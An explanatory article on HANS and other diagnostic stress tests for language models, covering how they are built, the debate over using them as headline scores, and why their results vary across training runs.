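# Diagnostic stress tests such as HANS: unreliable as benchmark scores, useful for comparing models

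## What is a diagnostic stress test, and what does HANS test?

A diagnostic stress test is a set of test examples built to find out whether a machine learning model makes one particular kind of error. It is also called a diagnostic set, analysis set or challenge set. The standard example in language processing is HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), which McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) introduced in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*. HANS contains 30,000 pairs of short English sentences, and a model that relies only on the words the two sentences share will get half of the pairs wrong.

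A benchmark serves a different purpose. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a combination of test data and a metric that a community of researchers adopts as a shared way to compare methods. The metric reduces a model's successes and failures to one number, the benchmark score, and the model with the best score counts as the state of the art. The GLUE benchmark (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), for example, averages each model's results on nine English sentence-understanding tasks and ranks models by that average on a public leaderboard.

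Benchmarks and diagnostic sets also get their examples differently. Most benchmark data in language processing comes from ordinary text, according to the survey *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing* (2018), so a grammatical construction appears in the test about as often as in the source. The score therefore reflects the average case, and a model can fail on a rare construction every time with almost no effect on its score. Builders of diagnostic sets instead choose the cases they want to study, regardless of how often those occur in ordinary text. Evaluators of machine translation were already doing this around 1990, but the practice lapsed for a couple of decades before returning with neural networks. According to the survey, though, whether a system should do well on specially chosen cases depends on what one wants from it.

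### The task and its training data

HANS covers a single task, natural language inference (NLI), which means deciding whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis. For example, the premise "At 8:34, the Boston Center controller received a third transmission from American 11" implies the hypothesis "The Boston Center controller got a third transmission from American 11", so the right label is *entailment*. A hypothesis that denied the transmission would be labeled *contradiction*, and one that the premise neither implies nor contradicts, such as "The controller was tired", would be labeled *neutral*.

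The pair comes from the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), a set of 433,000 such pairs introduced in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017). Its premises come from ten genres, including government reports, travel guides, telephone conversations and fiction. For each premise, crowdworkers wrote one sentence that was definitely correct, one that might be correct, and one that was definitely incorrect. The training set has 392,702 pairs from five of the genres. Half of the test data comes from the same five genres (the "matched" part) and half from the other five ("mismatched"). Researchers usually train a model on MNLI before testing it on HANS.

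### Three shortcuts, and why MNLI invites them

A heuristic here is a shortcut that gives the right answer on most training examples but fails on others. McCoy and colleagues suspected that models trained on MNLI learn three such heuristics. The *lexical overlap* heuristic is to label a hypothesis as entailed by the premise if all its words appear in the premise, in any order. The *subsequence* heuristic is to do so if the hypothesis is an unbroken run of words from the premise. The *constituent* heuristic is to do so if the hypothesis is a complete grammatical unit within the premise, such as a clause.

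All three often work. McCoy and colleagues counted the MNLI training examples that support each heuristic and those that contradict it:

| Heuristic | A pair it gets right | A pair it gets wrong | Supporting | Contradicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | The lawyer was advised by the actor. → The actor advised the lawyer. | The doctor was paid by the actor. → The doctor paid the actor. | 2,158 | 261 |
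| Subsequence | Angry tourists helped the lawyer. → Tourists helped the lawyer. | The doctor near the actor danced. → The actor danced. | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | The lawyer knew that the judges shouted. → The judges shouted. | If the artist slept, the actor ran. → The artist slept. | 1,004 | 58 |

The broader counts include the narrower ones, since every constituent is also a subsequence and every subsequence uses only words from the premise. When a training hypothesis uses only words from its premise, "entailment" is the right label 89% of the time. The figure is about 95% for the two narrower heuristics, subsequence and constituent. Training therefore seldom penalises a model for using these heuristics.

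Of the 261 examples that contradict the overlap rule, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" → "I care". A model can handle these by learning a second shortcut, that a missing negation means contradiction, while keeping the overlap rule. Only the other 128 pairs, out of 392,702, push it towards a better rule. McCoy and colleagues conjectured that this scarcity comes from crowdsourcing and not from any one genre. If so, other crowdsourced datasets would have it too.

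For the same reason, a good MNLI score is no evidence that a model avoids the shortcuts. If cases that contradict the shortcuts are as rare in the test data as in the training data, a model that gets every one of them wrong loses less than a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy. A test for the shortcuts therefore needs many of those cases.

### How HANS is built

McCoy and colleagues generated the examples from templates, which are sentence patterns with slots. One subsequence template is "The N₁ P the N₂ V → The N₂ V", where N is a noun, P a preposition and V a verb. Filling the slots gives "The lawyer by the actor ran → The actor ran", and the hypothesis does not follow. For each heuristic, the team wrote five templates whose examples support it and five whose examples contradict it, then generated 1,000 examples from each template. This gives 30 sentence types, called subcases, and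 10,000 examples per heuristic. Some subcases have a few variants, but examples of the same variant differ in little except vocabulary.

HANS also keeps the heuristics separate. In its lexical overlap examples, the hypothesis is never a subsequence of the premise, and in its subsequence examples, the hypothesis is never a constituent of the premise. The subsequence and constituent heuristics therefore cannot cause a failure on the lexical overlap examples.

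HANS has two labels, *entailment* and *non-entailment*, instead of MNLI's three, because neutral and contradiction are hard to tell apart in sentences like these. For example, "The judge helped the actor" suggests that the actor did not help the judge, but doesn't rule it out. To score a model trained on MNLI, evaluators take its highest-scoring label and count both "neutral" and "contradiction" as non-entailment.

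Two further controls rule out other explanations for a model's answers. First, a model could reject "The book read the student" because it is absurd, without using the grammar. The core vocabulary therefore contains only nouns that make sense as the subject of every verb, or as the object of every verb that takes one. Second, "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model whose training data contained "believed" only with a plain object would have little basis for learning this. McCoy and colleagues therefore chose verbs that occur at least 50 times in the MNLI training set in each construction relevant to the example.

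A model that follows the heuristics will answer "entailment" for every example, so it will score 100% on the half of HANS where the heuristics give the right answer and 0% on the half where they give the wrong one. Guessing would give 50% on each half.

### The 2019 result

McCoy and colleagues trained four models on MNLI and ran them on HANS. DA (Decomposable Attention) ignores word order, ESIM processes a sentence as a sequence, and SPINN works from a parse tree. BERT, then a state-of-the-art model, had already learned from a very large body of text before its fine-tuning, or further training, on MNLI. The HANS columns give accuracy for lexical overlap, subsequence and constituent examples, in that order:

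| Model | MNLI test accuracy | HANS, correct answer "entailment" | HANS, correct answer "non-entailment" |
|---|---|---|---|
| DA | 72% | 99 / 100 / 97% | 1 / 2 / 3% |
| ESIM | 77% | 98 / 100 / 99% | 1 / 2 / 1% |
| SPINN | 67% | 96 / 96 / 93% | 2 / 6 / 11% |
| BERT | 84% | 95 / 99 / 98% | 16 / 4 / 16% |

The models behaved almost exactly as the heuristics predict. No model scored below 93% on examples where the heuristics give the right answer. On examples where they give the wrong one, nine of the twelve results were under 10% and the best was 16%. Linguists who had never seen HANS got 97% of a sample right, so the examples are solvable. McCoy and colleagues mainly blame the training data, partly because adding HANS-like examples to it removed most of the failures.

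An average over all 30,000 examples would have hidden this. BERT's six results average 55% and DA's average 50%, which looks like guessing, but the models were giving nearly the same answer every time. Averages within one heuristic also hide differences between subcases. BERT's 16% on lexical overlap includes 39% on one subcase and 0% on two others.

The acronym recalls Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to perform simple intellectual tasks but relied on involuntary cues from its handler. In *NLP's Clever Hans Moment has Arrived* (The Gradient, 2019), Benjamin Heinzerling described the HANS result as an example of the same effect.

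All four models are old, but the pattern persists where researchers still use them. In *UNMASK* (2026), a comparison of methods for removing shortcuts, BERT with ordinary training averaged 9.5%, 1.4% and 5.3% on the three non-entailment parts over three runs. Developers of large language models have mostly stopped using NLI. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found that GPT-3 was the only major release to include an NLI result. Madaan and colleagues ran HANS and four other NLI sets on Llama 3.1 and Mistral models without fine-tuning. Accuracy on HANS was poor when the prompt contained no worked examples and much better with even one, and larger models did clearly better than smaller ones.

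Researchers also still use HANS as a probe. *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025) fine-tuned a Llama 2 model on MNLI, measured its general NLI ability by its MNLI accuracy, and used HANS only to look for one known blind spot.

### Other diagnostic sets

The survey *Beyond Leaderboards* (2020) credits the term "stress test" in NLI to Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018), in *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*. They borrowed it from engineering, where testers push a system beyond its normal operating capacity to find its weak points. Naik and colleagues sorted the errors of a leading MNLI model into six apparent causes and generated a large set of examples for each. Two sets test reasoning, one about antonyms ("I love the Cinderella story" paired with "I hate the Cinderella story") and one about numbers. Another introduces spelling errors.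 The other three add a distraction that cannot change the correct label. For example, the word overlap set adds "and true is true" to the end of the hypothesis, and another set adds "and false is not true", which contains a negation. The model's accuracy fell from 74% on MNLI to 47% on the word overlap set, 21% on numbers and 15% on antonyms, compared with 33% for guessing.

Their word overlap set is easy to confuse with the lexical overlap part of HANS. Both test for reliance on shared words, but the added phrase lowers the overlap between the sentences, whereas in HANS the overlap is always complete. A model could therefore improve on one without improving on the other.

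Adversarial SQuAD applies the idea to reading comprehension, where a model answers a question by selecting text from a paragraph. Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, added one misleading sentence to the end of each paragraph. In their example, the question is which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII. The paragraph names John Elway, and the added sentence mentions a Jeff Dean who had jersey number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". The model switched its answer from Elway to Dean. Across sixteen published models, the average F1 score, which gives partial credit for partly correct answers, fell from 75% to 36%. That drop is for AddSent, the version that uses the most damaging of several candidate sentences for each model. A less damaging version, AddOneSent, uses one chosen at random.

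GLUE has a diagnostic set, separate from the nine tasks that make up the leaderboard average. It contains 1,100 handmade NLI examples tagged with the phenomena they involve, from double negation to world knowledge. Wang and colleagues offered it "not as a benchmark, but as an analysis tool". Because they had picked the examples by hand, they did not expect results on the set to reflect a model's overall performance. They recommended using it to compare models, but not to compare one category of example with another.

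### The advice of Zhou and colleagues

Two years later, Zhou, Nie and colleagues (2020) made a similar recommendation for diagnostic sets in general in *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets*. They trained the same models ten times with different seeds (the numbers that fix the random choices in a training run) and tested them on HANS, the Naik stress tests, Adversarial SQuAD and several other sets. Their main finding was that accuracy on some of these sets varies far more from run to run than accuracy on MNLI.

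Zhou and colleagues warned against reading results on analysis datasets as benchmark scores. They said researchers should use these datasets "only as toolkits to probe model/architecture changes", because they are "easy to overfit". To overfit a test is to raise the score by fitting features peculiar to the test, without a matching gain in the skill it is meant to measure. The advice is in a footnote to a side experiment, in which a different way of choosing among saved copies of a model had raised the average accuracy on several of these datasets.

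The footnote makes two claims that need separate support. The first is that nobody should report a result on HANS or a similar set as a measure of how good a model is at NLI, or rank models by it. Zhou and colleagues give overfitting as the reason, but they ran no experiment designed to demonstrate it, and their paper instead documents instability at length. The second claim is that the same results are useful for examining what happens when someone changes a model or its architecture. Instability is a problem for this claim too, because when two models are compared on HANS, each score may move by several points if the training is repeated.

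The paper's main text is also milder than the footnote. In it, Zhou and colleagues write that the datasets "can still serve as good evaluation tools", as long as researchers keep the instability in mind and report results from multiple runs.

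## Why report results on such a test as a headline score?

Zhou and colleagues' advice conflicts with what McCoy and colleagues hoped for when they built HANS. McCoy and colleagues wrote that the set could "motivate and measure progress" in NLI, which is very close to what a benchmark is for. They also concluded that a test set drawn from the same source as the training data may not show whether a model has learned the task.

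*How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?* (Linzen, 2020), a position paper by one of the three HANS authors, uses the word "not" to explain how an unreliable cue can raise a model's test accuracy. Crowdworkers asked to write a contradiction often just negate the sentence they are given, so "not" in a hypothesis tends to go with the label *contradiction*. The dataset's builders then split the examples at random into training and test sets, and the correlation holds in both. A model that has learned it gains accuracy on the test, even though a hypothesis containing "not" can also be entailed, as "The man is not sleeping" is by "The man is awake".

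Models also had little room left to improve on ordinary benchmarks. Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, reported that the best models had approached or passed human performance on all nine GLUE tasks. The organisers of SuperGLUE, its harder 2019 successor, had to reject most of the tasks researchers submitted because BERT already matched or beat a majority vote of crowdworkers on them. By 2021, models had almost no room left to improve on the eight tasks that had seemed hard enough. Yet the leading systems could still fail badly on simple cases that tested the same skills, and Bowman and Dahl cite HANS as evidence. Even BERT had plenty of room to improve on HANS when it appeared.

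The remaining argument for a headline score is that it influences what researchers work on. According to Linzen, groups with large engineering resources were raising leaderboard scores, while other groups documented the same models' failures in well-respected papers that had no influence on how mainstream models were built. GLUE also published results on its diagnostic examples, but they never got as much attention as the headline number. If researchers work on what the leaderboard counts, the way to get them to fix a weakness is to include it in the headline score. Linzen offers this as an observation about the field, without figures.

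### Linzen's proposal

Linzen wanted to keep leaderboards, because a shared score lets some groups build good tests while others build models to do well on them. Linzen proposed a new "Generalization Leaderboard" with different rules.

All models would learn from the same moderately sized text collections, some under 100 million words. Linzen estimates that pretraining text grew from 3.3 billion words for BERT in 2018 to about 130 billion for Google's T5 a year later, whereas a person hears fewer than 100 million before adulthood. A ranking that ignores how much text each model learned from compares architectures, text collections and computing budgets all at once.

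The test would use what Linzen calls normative evaluation, in which experts write controlled examples that express how someone ought to perform the task and that are hard to solve with shortcuts. HANS fits this description, but Adversarial SQuAD does not, because it was built by looking for changes that break a particular model. Nobody would fine-tune models on the test's data, since even a careful benchmark may contain accidental patterns that models could learn. Every result would include a breakdown by linguistic phenomenon, and the leaderboard could offer an alternative headline number that rewards a large gain in one category despite small losses in others.

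This argument supports a leaderboard made of many expert-written sets in several languages, but gives little support to a paper that ranks models by HANS alone. Linzen also mentions that BERT's sensitivity to word order varies widely with the starting weights and the order of the training examples, but proposes no rule for ranking models whose scores vary this way.

### Bowman and Dahl's objection

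Bowman and Dahl agree that the standard benchmarks were broken, but they want to replace them with better test sets drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Much of their paper is about adversarially collected sets, which keep only examples that fool some existing model, but they also object to expert-written sets.

When experts write a benchmark, the research community directly controls the data used to evaluate its own systems. Intentionally or not, the experts may fill the benchmark with phenomena that the field already studies and considers important. Bowman and Dahl think this can help in a diagnostic set, but they call it counterproductive in a benchmark that sets priorities for a whole task. They offer no data on how strong the effect is, but the origins of HANS fit their description. McCoy and Linzen had already studied one of its subsequence subcases in a pilot project,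 and several others come from psycholinguistic research on sentences that people misread. NLI models do make these errors, but that doesn't show that they are the most common or most harmful ones.

Part of the disagreement is about goals. Linzen wants models that learn language from as little text as people do and extend it to new structures as people do, so for him behaviour on rare constructions is central evidence. Bowman and Dahl want reliable performance on a well-defined task in a given domain, and are willing to collect as much data as that takes. For their purpose, a construction matters roughly to the extent that the domain requires it.

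They propose four criteria for a benchmark. HANS clearly meets one of them:

| Criterion | What it requires | How HANS does |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | A good score implies robust performance on the task within the domain | Fails: 30 sentence types, and every hypothesis reuses the premise's words |
| Reliable annotation | Labels are correct and unambiguous | Meets it |
| Statistical power | The set can detect any difference between models that matters | Doubtful, despite 30,000 examples |
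| Disincentives for bias | The benchmark reveals harmful social biases and does not reward them | Fails: it has no measure of bias |

HANS falls short on validity because it cannot show whether a model knows that "received" implies "got", or that five is more than three. Bowman and Dahl also argue that a clear improvement on a valid benchmark should bring a similar improvement on any other valid test of the same task and domain. When McCoy and colleagues added HANS-like examples to the training data, SPINN did very well on HANS, but its MNLI accuracy fell from 67.0% to 63.9%. BERT's MNLI accuracy barely changed, from 84.1% to 84.4%, but this is weak evidence because MNLI has so few cases where better syntax would help. SPINN's result is stronger evidence, because a ranking by HANS would have counted the retrained model as a great advance even though it did worse on MNLI.

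The labels of HANS are sound, because they follow from the templates and linguists agreed with nearly all of them. But crowdworkers got only 76% right, compared with 92% on MNLI in an earlier study. Some of the constructions mislead people too. In an older experiment, some participants who read "As Jerry played the violin gathered dust in the attic" then answered that Jerry had played the violin. A headline claim of "human-level" performance on HANS would therefore depend heavily on which humans took the test.

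Bowman and Dahl estimate that a few thousand examples are enough to detect an improvement from 80% to 81%, and that detecting one from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many. These estimates treat each example as separate evidence. HANS has less statistical power than its large size suggests, because a model that mishandles one of the thousand sentences from a template is likely to mishandle many of the others.

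Bowman and Dahl believed that no benchmark for a broad and difficult language task met all four criteria, so failing some of them does not set HANS apart from MNLI. But a crowdsourced set like MNLI could be improved, for example by letting experts add examples where its coverage is thin, as Bowman and Dahl suggest. They also estimate that 500,000 examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million at $15 an hour. More money would not broaden HANS in the same way, because its builders made it narrow on purpose.

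### Compromises in use

GLUE's website shows the diagnostic results for each category, separately from the ranking. Wang and colleagues gave two reasons not to read these results as an overall score. The examples were hand-picked, and NLI has no natural distribution of inputs, so nobody can say how often double negation should occur in a test. Keeping the results out of the ranking protects readers from a misleading number but, if Linzen is right, it also allowed most of them to ignore the results.

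Bowman and Dahl recommend a similar arrangement for social bias. Experts would build a family of small test sets, each for one type of bias, and researchers would run all of them whenever they ran the main test. SuperGLUE had already tried to enforce something like this by requiring users to run their models on Winogender before they could see their test results on any other task. Winogender tests whether irrelevant information about gender changes a model's judgment of whom a pronoun refers to. A large majority of the papers that reported SuperGLUE test results still left out the Winogender number. One remedy Bowman and Dahl consider is to release only a combined score, so that nobody can separate the main result from the bias result. This would make a diagnostic test part of the headline score, a practice they otherwise criticize. Their reason is the same as Linzen's, that researchers pass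 over what they are free to omit.

The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition since 2023, includes a targeted test in its scores. Entrants train language models on at most 10 million or 100 million words, much as Linzen had proposed. Linzen is one of the organisers, and Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, cite the 2020 paper to explain why they limit the data. One of the scored tests, BLiMP, uses minimal pairs, which are pairs of sentences that differ in a grammatical detail, such as "The dogs bark" and "The dogs barks". A model gets a pair right if it assigns a higher probability to the acceptable sentence. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 pairs, covering 12 phenomena. The overall score is the plain average of the 67 results, as *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) explains.

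BLiMP was only one part of the 2025 evaluation, which also included seven tasks from GLUE and SuperGLUE, a test of world knowledge and several others (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). The organisers gave separate awards for language tasks and for likeness to humans, which includes predicting how long people take to read a word. The two awards went to different models in the 100-million-word track. The organisers also kept three tasks secret until two weeks before the deadline, to control for overfitting to the public ones.

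In the 2025 results, some entries did about as well on BLiMP as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, but the entries still fell short of it on the GLUE tasks. A ranking by BLiMP alone would have hidden that gap.

The 2026 rules keep this design. In *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues (2026) announced that much of the evaluation would again compare the probabilities of two texts, and that new hidden tasks would appear shortly before the deadline. *Subword Segmental BabyLMs* (2026) lists the tasks for the two English tracks: BLiMP and its supplement, four other tests that need no fine-tuning, seven that do, and comparisons with human reading and word learning. The list includes MNLI as a fine-tuning task but does not include HANS.

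Even so, people take BLiMP scores out of context. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026), a paper about a model trained only on French, reports 85.97% on a Quebec French version of BLiMP. It notes that this is higher than the best scores on the BabyLM leaderboard of 6 May 2026, which were 80.75% for English, 81.70% for Dutch and 78.60% for Chinese. But the paper also describes each version as a separate test, so the comparison cannot show that the French model has learned its grammar better.

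BabyLM offers some support for the view that scoring a test attracts work on it. The 2025 edition drew 32 models, and *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax learning* (2026) describes the entrants as competing to do well on specific syntactic benchmarks. But the challenge also appeals to groups with small budgets and to people who study how children learn, so the effect of scoring BLiMP is hard to isolate. BabyLM is also a limited precedent for HANS, because BLiMP covers far more constructions and counts as only one test among many.

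### What recent reviews recommend

*In Benchmarks We Trust ... Or Not?* (Gevers, De Marez and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 2024 in which newer models still exploit lexical overlap in NLI, the weakness that HANS tests for. The EMNLP paper surveys flaws in benchmarks and proposes two checklists, one for people who create benchmarks and one for people who use them. It also discusses supplementing a benchmark's score with very small test suites that check whether a model will work in a particular real application.

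*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies a requirement from psychological testing: scores on tests of the same ability should rise and fall together across models, in a pattern that also distinguishes that ability from others. The four models tested in 2019 show no sign of this for HANS and MNLI. SPINN had the lowest MNLI accuracy of the four but did better than DA and ESIM on all three non-entailment parts of HANS. Four models with scores near zero on those parts are too few to settle the question, but anyone presenting HANS as a measure of NLI ability would need to show that its scores agree with MNLI scores.

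In the largest of these reviews, *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) worked with a team of 29 experts to examine 445 papers that introduced benchmarks for language models. They looked at construct validity, or how well a score supports claims about the ability it is meant to measure. The validity of HANS therefore depends on the claim. As a test of whether a model relies on three particular shortcuts, HANS follows several of their recommendations, because its builders defined the shortcuts exactly, measured them separately and controlled for other explanations. But it fails their recommendation that the items should represent the whole task if it is used to claim that one model is better at NLI than another.

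Bean and colleagues advise including items in a benchmark that test known weaknesses of language models, reporting each component of an ability separately, and keeping some items private. Ordinary benchmarks often fall short of their standards too. Only 53.4% of the papers they reviewed gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was supposed to, and only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

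## Why does the score change when the same model is trained again?

Few benchmark papers give uncertainty estimates, but these are especially important for HANS because chance has a large effect on its scores. The random seed sets some of the starting weights and the order of the training examples, so fine-tuning again with another seed produces a slightly different model. The two models will score almost the same on an ordinary test set, but their HANS scores can be far apart.

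### One hundred copies of BERT

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times. Every copy started from the same pretrained BERT and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the classifier, a small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three NLI labels.

On MNLI the copies were nearly interchangeable. Their accuracy on held-out examples ran from 83.6% to 84.8%, and any two copies gave the same label to 93.1% of the examples on average. Of the 9,815 examples, all 100 copies got 6,526 right and all 100 got 526 wrong. On HANS the same copies behaved very differently from one another:

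| Part of HANS | Lowest | Highest | Mean | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment, lexical overlap | 93% | 98% | 96% | 1 |
| Entailment, subsequence | 98% | 100% | 99% | under 1 |
| Entailment, constituent | 96% | 100% | 99% | 1 |
| Non-entailment, lexical overlap | 5% | 55% | 28% | 12 |
| Non-entailment, subsequence | 1% | 14% | 5% | 2 |
| Non-entailment, constituent | 3% | 24% | 13% | 4 |

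Accuracy on single subcases varied even more. One of the simplest subcases swaps the subject and object, as in "The doctor visited the lawyer → The lawyer visited the doctor". Accuracy there ranged from 0% to 66%, with a mean of 19%. On sentences such as "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors → The doctors saw the manager", accuracy ranged from 4% to 76%.

BERT's score of 16% on non-entailed lexical overlap in the original HANS paper is therefore one result from a wide range, one standard deviation below the mean of the 100 copies. If two laboratories each fine-tune BERT once, the difference between their scores on this part of HANS has a standard deviation of about 17 points (12 × √2). A ranking based on one run per model could easily reverse if the models were trained again.

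Some of the original findings do not depend on the seed. No copy got more than 4% on passives ("The senators were helped by the managers → The senators helped the managers") or more than 2% on pairs like "The senators paid in the office danced → The senators paid in the office". A single run can reveal failures like these, but only repeated runs could show how consistent they were.

McCoy and colleagues think that many different sets of weights fit MNLI about equally well, and that chance decides which one training reaches. This is consistent with how few MNLI examples contradict the heuristics. To reduce the variation, they suggest using models with a stronger built-in preference for the right kind of rule, or training data that covers more constructions. They also expect that the copies would have varied even more if each had been pretrained separately.

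### The same pattern in other models and tests

Zhou and colleagues had only ten runs per model, but they covered eight models and many more tests. They trained the NLI models on both MNLI and SNLI, an older NLI dataset. To compare test sets of different sizes, they multiplied the standard deviation on each set by the square root of its number of examples, then divided by the same quantity for MNLI. If a model's answers to different examples varied independently, this ratio would usually be close to 1.

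The highest ratio was 27.4, for a large version of RoBERTa (a successor to BERT) on the numerical stress test. The model averaged 61% there with a standard deviation of 5.3 points, compared with 0.17 points on MNLI. On HANS, the ratios ranged from 6.6 to 18.5 for the two sizes of BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, another pretrained model.

The older ESIM model had a ratio of only 0.8 on HANS, but it averaged 49.9%, the score of a model that answers "entailment" nearly every time. Low variation can therefore mean that every run fails in the same way, rather than that the model has learned the grammar reliably.

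Some diagnostic sets are stable. EQUATE, which tests reasoning about quantities, has one part drawn from real-world text and one made of controlled synthetic examples. For the smaller BERT, the ratio was 1.0 on the natural part and 13.2 on the synthetic part. It was also about 1 on SNLI-hard, which leaves out the SNLI test examples that a model can solve through accidental patterns in the data.

Scores also changed within a single training run. Zhou and colleagues saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, 117 in all. Accuracy on MNLI followed a smooth curve, while accuracy on HANS and the numerical test fluctuated. On the numerical test, two neighbouring checkpoints could score very differently. Stopping training slightly earlier could therefore change the result as much as changing the seed.

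Researchers usually pick a checkpoint by its accuracy on a standard validation set, but this accuracy is a poor guide to stress-test scores. Zhou and colleagues ranked the checkpoints within each training run by their scores on each test, then compared the rankings. The rank correlation was above 0.95 among the standard NLI sets but low between most other pairs of tests, especially between the standard sets and the stress tests for numbers and word overlap.

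### Splitting the variance in two

An accuracy score can vary because individual answers change independently or because many change together. Zhou and colleagues separated these two causes using standard algebra.

Let Cᵢ be 1 if the model gets example i right and 0 if it gets it wrong. Accuracy on N examples is the average of these values:

Acc = (1/N) × (C₁ + C₂ + … + C_N)

Each Cᵢ can change from one training run to the next, so each has a variance over runs, Var(Cᵢ). Each pair of examples also has a covariance, Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ), which is positive if the model tends to get both right in the same runs and both wrong in the same runs. The variance of a sum is the sum of the covariances of every term with every term. The covariance of a term with itself is its variance, and every other pair appears twice, so:

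Var(Acc) = (1/N²) × [sum of all Var(Cᵢ)] + (2/N²) × [sum of Cov(Cᵢ, Cⱼ) over all pairs i < j]

A value that is always 0 or 1 has a variance of at most 0.25, so the single-example part is at most 0.25/N and shrinks as the test grows. The covariance part sums over N(N−1)/2 pairs, which almost cancels the division by N². This part therefore roughly equals the average covariance between two examples, and a longer test of the same kind doesn't reduce it.

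For the smaller BERT, the square roots of these quantities, in percentage points, were:

| Test set | Total | Single-example part | Covariance part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI (matched) | 0.24 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| HANS | 1.51 | 0.10 | 1.51 |
| Numerical stress test | 3.76 | 0.33 | 3.74 |
| EQUATE, natural | 0.66 | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| EQUATE, synthetic | 3.47 | 0.31 | 3.45 |

The figures are square roots, so only their squares add up. For MNLI, 0.18² + 0.16² ≈ 0.24². Covariance makes up a little under half of the variance on MNLI and more than 99% on HANS.

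Individual answers to HANS are about as steady as answers to MNLI. Multiplying the single-example part of the variance by N gives the average variance of one answer, which is about 0.03 on both tests. The HANS score varies more because its answers change together. The average covariance between two HANS examples is only about 0.0002, but it has a large effect because there are 450 million pairs.

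### Why templates make answers change together

All the examples from one HANS template have the same grammar, so a model that has learned to tell subjects from objects will get many of the 1,000 subject-object swaps right together. In the 100-copy study, accuracy on these examples averaged 19%, with a standard deviation of 17 points between runs. If the answers had been independent, the standard deviation would have been 1.2 points.

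Zhou and colleagues found direct evidence of this when they plotted the correlation between every pair of HANS examples, arranged in template order. The plot showed blocks of high correlation that matched the templates. The same plot for MNLI showed uniformly low correlations.

Correlation can also cross from one template to another. The HANS pair with the highest covariance consists of these two examples:

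- "Though the author encouraged the lawyer, the tourist waited → The author encouraged the lawyer" (entailment)
- "The lawyer thought that the senators supported the manager → The senators supported the manager" (non-entailment)

The two examples have a covariance of 0.278, the highest that ten runs allow, so BERT got both right in five runs and both wrong in the other five. A general shift towards answering "non-entailment" cannot explain this, because it would have made one answer right and the other wrong. BERT seems to have differed between runs in how it treated a clause inside a longer sentence, where the correct answer depends on whether "though" or "thought that" introduces the clause.

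Adversarial SQuAD has a milder form of the problem. Its builders sometimes added two very similar misleading sentences to the same paragraph, and a model fooled by one is likely to be fooled by the other. BERT's normalised variation was 2.6 times as large on AddSent as on ordinary SQuAD, and 1.6 times as large on AddOneSent.

### Are the differences between runs real?

A seed that gives a high score may have produced a better model, or one that just happens to do well on the particular test examples. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, worked out how to tell these apart.

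Jordan trained an image classifier 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. The best and worst runs differed by 1.4 points on the 10,000 test images. Jordan then split those images in half and checked whether runs that did well on one half also did well on the other. The top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, so almost all of the apparent difference in quality was luck.

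Jordan also proved that multiplying the covariance part of the variance by N/(N−1) gives an unbiased estimate of how much the runs' scores would vary on an unlimited supply of examples from the same source. For CIFAR-10, the standard deviation between runs was 0.15 points on the test set, but the estimate for unlimited examples was only 0.03 points.

Zhou and colleagues calculated this same covariance, so Jordan's result applies to their table. It implies that the differences between runs on HANS are almost entirely real. Runs that did well on the original examples would also do well on another 30,000 generated from the same templates. The proof assumes that test examples come independently from one source, so it does not show that the differences would hold for constructions outside the 30 subcases.

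Jordan found the same contrast with images. Among 1,000 classifiers trained on ImageNet, a large photo collection, the real standard deviation was 0.03 points on ordinary test photos and 0.26 points on a test set of sketches. HANS sentences, like the sketches, are unlike most of what the model saw in training. Jordan did not establish why unfamiliar data has this effect, but pointed to earlier theoretical work on a simple model whose behaviour depended more on its starting weights when the inputs were unlike the training data.

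Some models also vary between training runs when the test data comes from the same source as the training data. Jordan fine-tuned two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. On such test data, the real standard deviation of the score was 0.2 points for the smaller model and 2.1 for the larger one. High variation on HANS alone therefore suggests that the training data does not determine which rule the model learns, while high variation everywhere suggests a problem with the training procedure.

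Fixing the seed would make a result repeatable but no more representative, because any small change to the procedure has about the same effect as a new seed. Jordan multiplied a single weight by 1.001 before training and left the seed unchanged. After a long training run, the altered and unaltered networks classified 5.14% of test images differently, compared with 5.19% for two networks with different seeds.

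### What if the builders had written other examples?

A model's score also depends on which examples are in the test. Retraining the model and scoring it on the same test can't measure this source of uncertainty, which would remain even if training involved no randomness.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, illustrates the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions with a test of 100 true-or-false questions, on which model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52. Even if each model always gives the same answers, B is not reliably better, because another 100 questions could easily have favoured A. Wang points out that this uncertainty matters only if the questions stand for something broader. It matters little when measuring how BERT does on the 30 sentence types in HANS, but it does matter when using those results to judge how well BERT handles English syntax.

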